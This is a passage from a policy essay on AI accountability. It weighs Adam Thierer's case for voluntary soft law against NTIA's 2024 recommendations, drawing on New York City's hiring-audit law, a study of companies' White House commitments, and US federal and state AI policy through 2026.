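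Enforcement was weak as well. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection for July 2023 through June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that his audit called the department's enforcement system "ineffective". The system relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

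Weak enforcement can also make skipping an audit cheaper than paying for one. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An employer that saw a 5% chance of paying that yearly amount would expect to lose about $27,000, so it would save money by skipping any audit that cost more.

The penalty may soon be more of a threat. DCI Consulting, which performs these audits, says in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to list their automated hiring tools and to expect more aggressive enforcement by the department, which has a new commissioner and a bigger budget.

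Thierer could fairly cite New York as a case in which compulsory audits produced paperwork but little knowledge. The city's experience supports his warning about measurement, but it is weaker evidence for leaving audits voluntary, because the worst failures came from the parts of the law that left employers a choice. Employers decided whether the law covered them, and those that withheld a bad result ran little risk of a fine. Under a purely voluntary system, they would have had the same reasons to withhold bad results and no legal duty to disclose them. Still, supporters of compulsory audits can't assume that the next legislature will write a tighter law. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that industry lobbying shaped the city's definition of a covered tool.

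The Chamber of Commerce is still resisting new duties in the city. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects on its behalf that several AI bills before the City Council would hold companies to standards that nobody has written yet. He wants clear public standards before enforcement begins. That is a reasonable request after Local Law 144, and a legislature could grant it and still make audits compulsory.

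### Soft law and the White House commitments

Thierer proposes soft law built on the NIST AI RMF instead of compulsory audits. NTIA and NIST could bring together developers and other interested parties to fit best practices to each use of AI, so that a hospital and a bank need not follow the same ones. He expects competition to help, since customers who care about privacy or security can choose a company that offers more of it.

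A group like this can revise a practice in months, with advice from people who know the systems, while an outdated statute may stay in force for years. However, a company can agree to a practice and then not follow it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving the public about its conduct, but only if someone discovers the deception.

Public agencies can be just as hard to check. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that DiNapoli's office had also reviewed New York City's own use of AI. The office found some progress since 2023, but was concerned that risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used.

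The best evidence on companies comes from promises they made to the White House. Seven AI companies signed eight commitments in July 2023, a month after Thierer's filing. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included adversarial testing, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and public reporting on what models can and can't do.

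In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 75.6% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion with their coauthors. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

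A low score means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. This matters most for model weight security, since describing defenses in detail can help an attacker. The average score there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no other company above two-thirds, it can't exceed 21%.) The study also can't show what the companies would have done had they promised nothing.

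The results for individual items are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a program to detect insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Thierer argues that developers have a powerful incentive to earn public trust, and the results suggest this incentive works best where disclosure helps to sell the product.

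No company received credit for helping citizens understand the nature, limits and effects of AI. This supports Thierer's claim that developers often fail to work with others on educating the public, which he gave as a reason for government to coordinate digital literacy efforts. But it also means that all 16 companies had signed a promise on the subject without leaving public evidence that they kept it.

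Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the commitments themselves, which were vague and had no monitoring system. They suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done about each commitment six months after making it. This would require no new statute, and the meetings Thierer wants NTIA and NIST to hold would be a good place to request the reports.

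## NTIA's March 2024 report and what followed

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* was published on March 27, 2024, eight months after the first companies signed the White House commitments. It made eight recommendations, some of which would turn voluntary practices into legal duties. Its principal author was Ellen Goodman, whose earlier paper Thierer had quoted on the immaturity of audits. Goodman still considered audits immature, but advised that federal AI policy should "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices."

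### The accountability chain

Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which information about an AI system lets someone evaluate it, and the evaluation gives courts, regulators or customers a reason to act. She cites a 2015 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused sellers of phone apps of deceptively claiming that the apps could detect melanoma from photographs of moles. The claim was public, a test could show whether it was true, and the FTC used consumer protection law to obtain a settlement barring the sellers from making deceptive health claims.

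The chain often fails at the first step because companies choose what to disclose. Many publish a "model card", a short document on a model's uses, performance and limits. The card for Meta's first LLaMA model broke down its training data by source, with 67% from one collection of web text and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Goodman observes that such differences make models hard to compare, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it. This is also a problem for Thierer, who expects competition to discipline developers, because customers can't reward a safer product if they can't identify it.

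For the evaluation stage, Goodman distinguishes two kinds of audit. One checks whether a system does what its developer claims, and the other measures it against outside criteria, such as whether it discriminates unlawfully. The first kind largely avoids Thierer's objection that nobody agrees on how to measure values like fairness. If a company says its software transcribes 95% of words correctly, an auditor can check that without settling any moral question. But a company could then escape scrutiny by claiming very little, so Goodman wants audits to apply substantive criteria whatever the developer has claimed. Thierer's objection does apply to those criteria. She answers that the law and norms of each field, such as housing or employment, will determine which differences in treatment are unacceptable. That works where the law is specific, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot.

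Goodman says least about consequences and calls the design of AI liability largely beyond her scope. She leaves open whether developers should pay for harm even without fault, how they should split the cost with the businesses that deploy their systems, and whether auditors should be liable for bad audits. NTIA mainly proposed a meeting of legal experts and affected groups on the subject, which matters most to Thierer's alternative because he relies heavily on lawsuits and enforcement after the fact.

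### The recommendations beside the filing

NTIA grouped its recommendations under guidance, support and regulatory requirements. The table sets each one beside the nearest position in Thierer's filing.

| NTIA's recommendation | Thierer's position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| **Guidance** | |
| 1. Develop guidelines for audits and auditors with interested parties | Hold such discussions, but keep government neutral on how to design an audit |
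| 2. Standardize what developers disclose | Compulsory transparency could endanger trade secrets, security and privacy |
| 3. Advise on how liability rules apply to AI, and add to them if needed | Courts and existing remedies can address new problems as they arise |
| **Support** | |
| 4. Pay for staff, test data, computing power and work on international standards | Not discussed |
| 5. Fund research on testing AI and tracing its output | Not discussed |
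| **Regulatory requirements** | |
| 6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems as needed | Encourage audits without forcing them; any mandate needs clear authority from Congress |
| 7. Build government capacity to handle risks that cut across industries | Use existing agencies, and have NTIA and NIST convene developers regularly |
| 8. Make federal contractors and grantees follow sound AI practices | Not discussed |

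Goodman and Thierer agreed on more than the last group suggests. Both wanted obligations to depend on risk, valued regulators who know their own industries, and wanted to build on NIST's work. Goodman considered it impractical to require certification of every AI system and acknowledged that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors. She also listed ways to make audits cheaper for small firms, such as restricting auditors to specific questions so that they don't need all of a company's data. But she gave no estimate of her own of what compulsory audits would cost, the figure Thierer most wanted policymakers to consider.

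NTIA addressed open-source AI, another of his concerns, in a separate report in July 2024. It concluded that it did not yet have enough evidence to justify restricting models whose weights anyone can download, and advised the government to monitor their risks.

Thierer and Goodman agree less about NIST than they seem to. Thierer considers it one of the main virtues of NIST's framework that it is voluntary. Goodman thinks voluntary standards can specify how to measure a risk without settling the important question of how much risk is too much, and that legal requirements have to set that limit. For instance, a standard might specify how to count a face-recognition system's false matches, but a police department still needs to know whether one false match in a thousand is acceptable before an arrest.

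She also found that consensus standards can be slow to develop and hard to access. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to go from a proposal to a published standard, and buying the standards that commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700. Thierer's case for soft law depends partly on its being faster than legislation, which may not be true of formal international standards, though it may well be true of informal codes of practice.

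### The burden of proof

NTIA and Thierer differ most sharply over who bears the burden of proof. Goodman writes that AI companies "should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed" and are trustworthy, and that this responsibility lasts as long as a system is in use. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had urged regulators to focus on the businesses that deploy algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how the algorithms affect people. NTIA wanted to hold developers responsible too, because they know things about their models that customers can't see.

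This is close to the presumption Thierer warned about, but it doesn't require approval before release. A company could meet the burden by publishing test results while its product is already on sale. The phrase "guilty until proven innocent" fits only where a product must stay off the market until someone certifies it, and NTIA was less definite about that. According to its summary, some high-risk systems should be evaluated both before and after release. The summary overstates the detailed recommendation, in which Goodman asks only for "additional consideration" of whether certification before release is necessary.

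Goodman sees some value in the delay, arguing that a little extra friction before release could "create breathing room for accountability mechanisms to catch up". Thierer thinks the same delay keeps useful products from the public, and neither of them measures it.

NTIA also did not settle what counts as "high risk." Goodman says the line is difficult to draw without a particular use in mind, and points to draft White House guidance for federal agencies, which listed types of AI presumed to affect rights or safety and allowed exemptions. The guidance is a sensible place to start, but a company reading the report in 2024 could not be sure whether a future audit rule would cover its product. NTIA did not answer Thierer's argument that algorithms are a form of speech, either.

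### Can a requirement make auditing mature?

In reply to the immaturity objection, Goodman concedes that auditing every high-risk system may not yet be feasible, so a requirement might need to take effect later. But she expects that "the ecosystem's maturity will be accelerated by forcing functions", meaning that the requirement would help the field develop. Once companies must buy audits, firms have a reason to train auditors, and standards bodies have a reason to finish their work.

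Financial auditing gives this argument some support, because lawmakers did not wait for the system to be perfect before requiring audits. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that the stock market crash of 1929 led to the first requirements for public companies to publish audited accounts, and that the collapse of Enron and other companies in the early 2000s led to stricter duties. However, accountants already had a profession and a common subject in 1929, whereas an AI auditor may have to examine systems as different as a hiring tool and a medical chatbot.

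New York City's hiring audits are a counterexample. The city created demand for audits, but much of what it got was weak or missing. A deadline alone evidently isn't enough, and financial auditing again suggests that auditors also need supervision. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board that registers accounting firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Goodman includes a similar board for AI among the ideas she drew from the comments, but she recognizes that strict rules on independence and expertise could leave too few qualified auditors, at least at first, and raise the price of an audit. On balance, her reply makes a persuasive case for a delayed requirement with supervised auditors, but a much weaker one for a requirement without supervision.

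Some testing doesn't require private auditors. Since 2002, NIST has tested companies' face-recognition software and published the results, which show differences in accuracy by race and gender. NIST doesn't decide who may sell the software, but this kind of public testing would give customers the information Thierer wants them to act on, at little cost to a small developer.

### The proposed registries

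NTIA proposed national registries of high-risk AI systems in use, harmful incidents, and audits that companies can disclose. The incident registry would resemble federal databases in aviation and medicine, which collect reports of safety problems so that others can learn from them. It would also help with the difficulty, described earlier, that people often can't sue over harm they don't know about. California alleges that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its incidents. A registry would have included them only if the law had required OpenAI to report them, and Goodman notes that filling such a database could require incentives or mandates.

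She mentions the risks that poorly defined rules could flood the database with trivial reports and that attackers could use published details to find a system's weaknesses. Thierer does not discuss registries, but his warning about a "paperwork-intensive" regime would apply to a badly designed registry. The burden would be fairly light if a company had to file a report only after a serious incident, and heavier if it had to register every product.

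### How NTIA used the filing

Goodman cites R Street once, in footnote 51, which refers to pages 10 to 12 of its comment. The footnote lists organizations that thought voluntary commitments to audits or other independent evaluations would be enough. The others are the Developers Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable and OpenAI. Goodman also lists OpenAI elsewhere as a supporter of licensing. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI wanted licenses for future, more capable models and voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release.

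The citation shows only that NTIA recorded Thierer's position accurately. Many other comments also include the points on which he and NTIA agree, so the agreement isn't evidence that he persuaded anyone. Goodman also traces the term "audit-washing" to a 2023 law journal article she wrote with Julia Tréhu.

### Federal policy from 2025

NTIA had designed much of its program to build on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed NIST to develop guidance on AI testing and required developers of the most capable new models to share information with the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. NTIA's recommendations were only advice, so they contained nothing to repeal, but in several of them NTIA had assumed that agencies would continue the work the order started.

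Some of that work continued after the revocation. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House called for more federal work on evaluating AI systems and continued support for a national research resource, both of which NTIA had wanted. The AI Safety Institute at NIST continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan gave it a role in testing leading models for national security risks. The prospect of compulsory audits for private developers disappeared. Under the plan, agencies were also to identify regulations that hindered AI and revise or repeal them. The resulting policy was much closer to Thierer's program than to NTIA's.

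It also exposed a weakness in his reliance on NIST. The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Thierer had praised the framework as the product of consensus, but soft law is easy to politicize because it is easy to update, and a new administration could order changes to the framework without a vote in Congress.

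The administration also used the government's purchasing power, as NTIA had recommended, though for a different purpose. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

Meanwhile, the main dispute had moved to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific rules for ten years, probably including New York City's audit law. The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. To discourage such laws, the order also told Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to withhold some remaining broadband money from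 states that had them.

### Thierer's later position and the bills of 2026

Thierer's general view has stayed the same, but he now wants a "learning period moratorium", during which Congress would hold back new AI regulation, including by the states. The 2023 filing is about federal agencies and does not mention this idea or state AI laws. Thierer proposed the moratorium in May 2024 and urged it on a House subcommittee a year later.

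This fits his preference for existing law, since the House provision would have left generally applicable laws in force, and a suit like California's could probably have gone ahead. The proposal fits less well with his earlier argument that Congress was too divided to pass broad technology laws, since a moratorium is itself one and the Senate vote showed how hard it would be to pass.

By late 2026, some members of Congress were proposing what he had warned against. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). The proposals, none of which is law, would each create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

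Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the policy Thierer described in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also goes beyond NTIA, which had asked only for further consideration of certification in some cases. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a delay like the one Goodman had suggested for audits.

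If Congress passed these bills, Thierer's objection about legal authority would no longer apply, but his objections about delay and foreign competition would, most strongly to the MONITOR Act. The bills also conflict with his newer demand for limits on state regulation. None of them would override stronger state laws, so a developer could need federal approval for a model and still have to meet California's rules.
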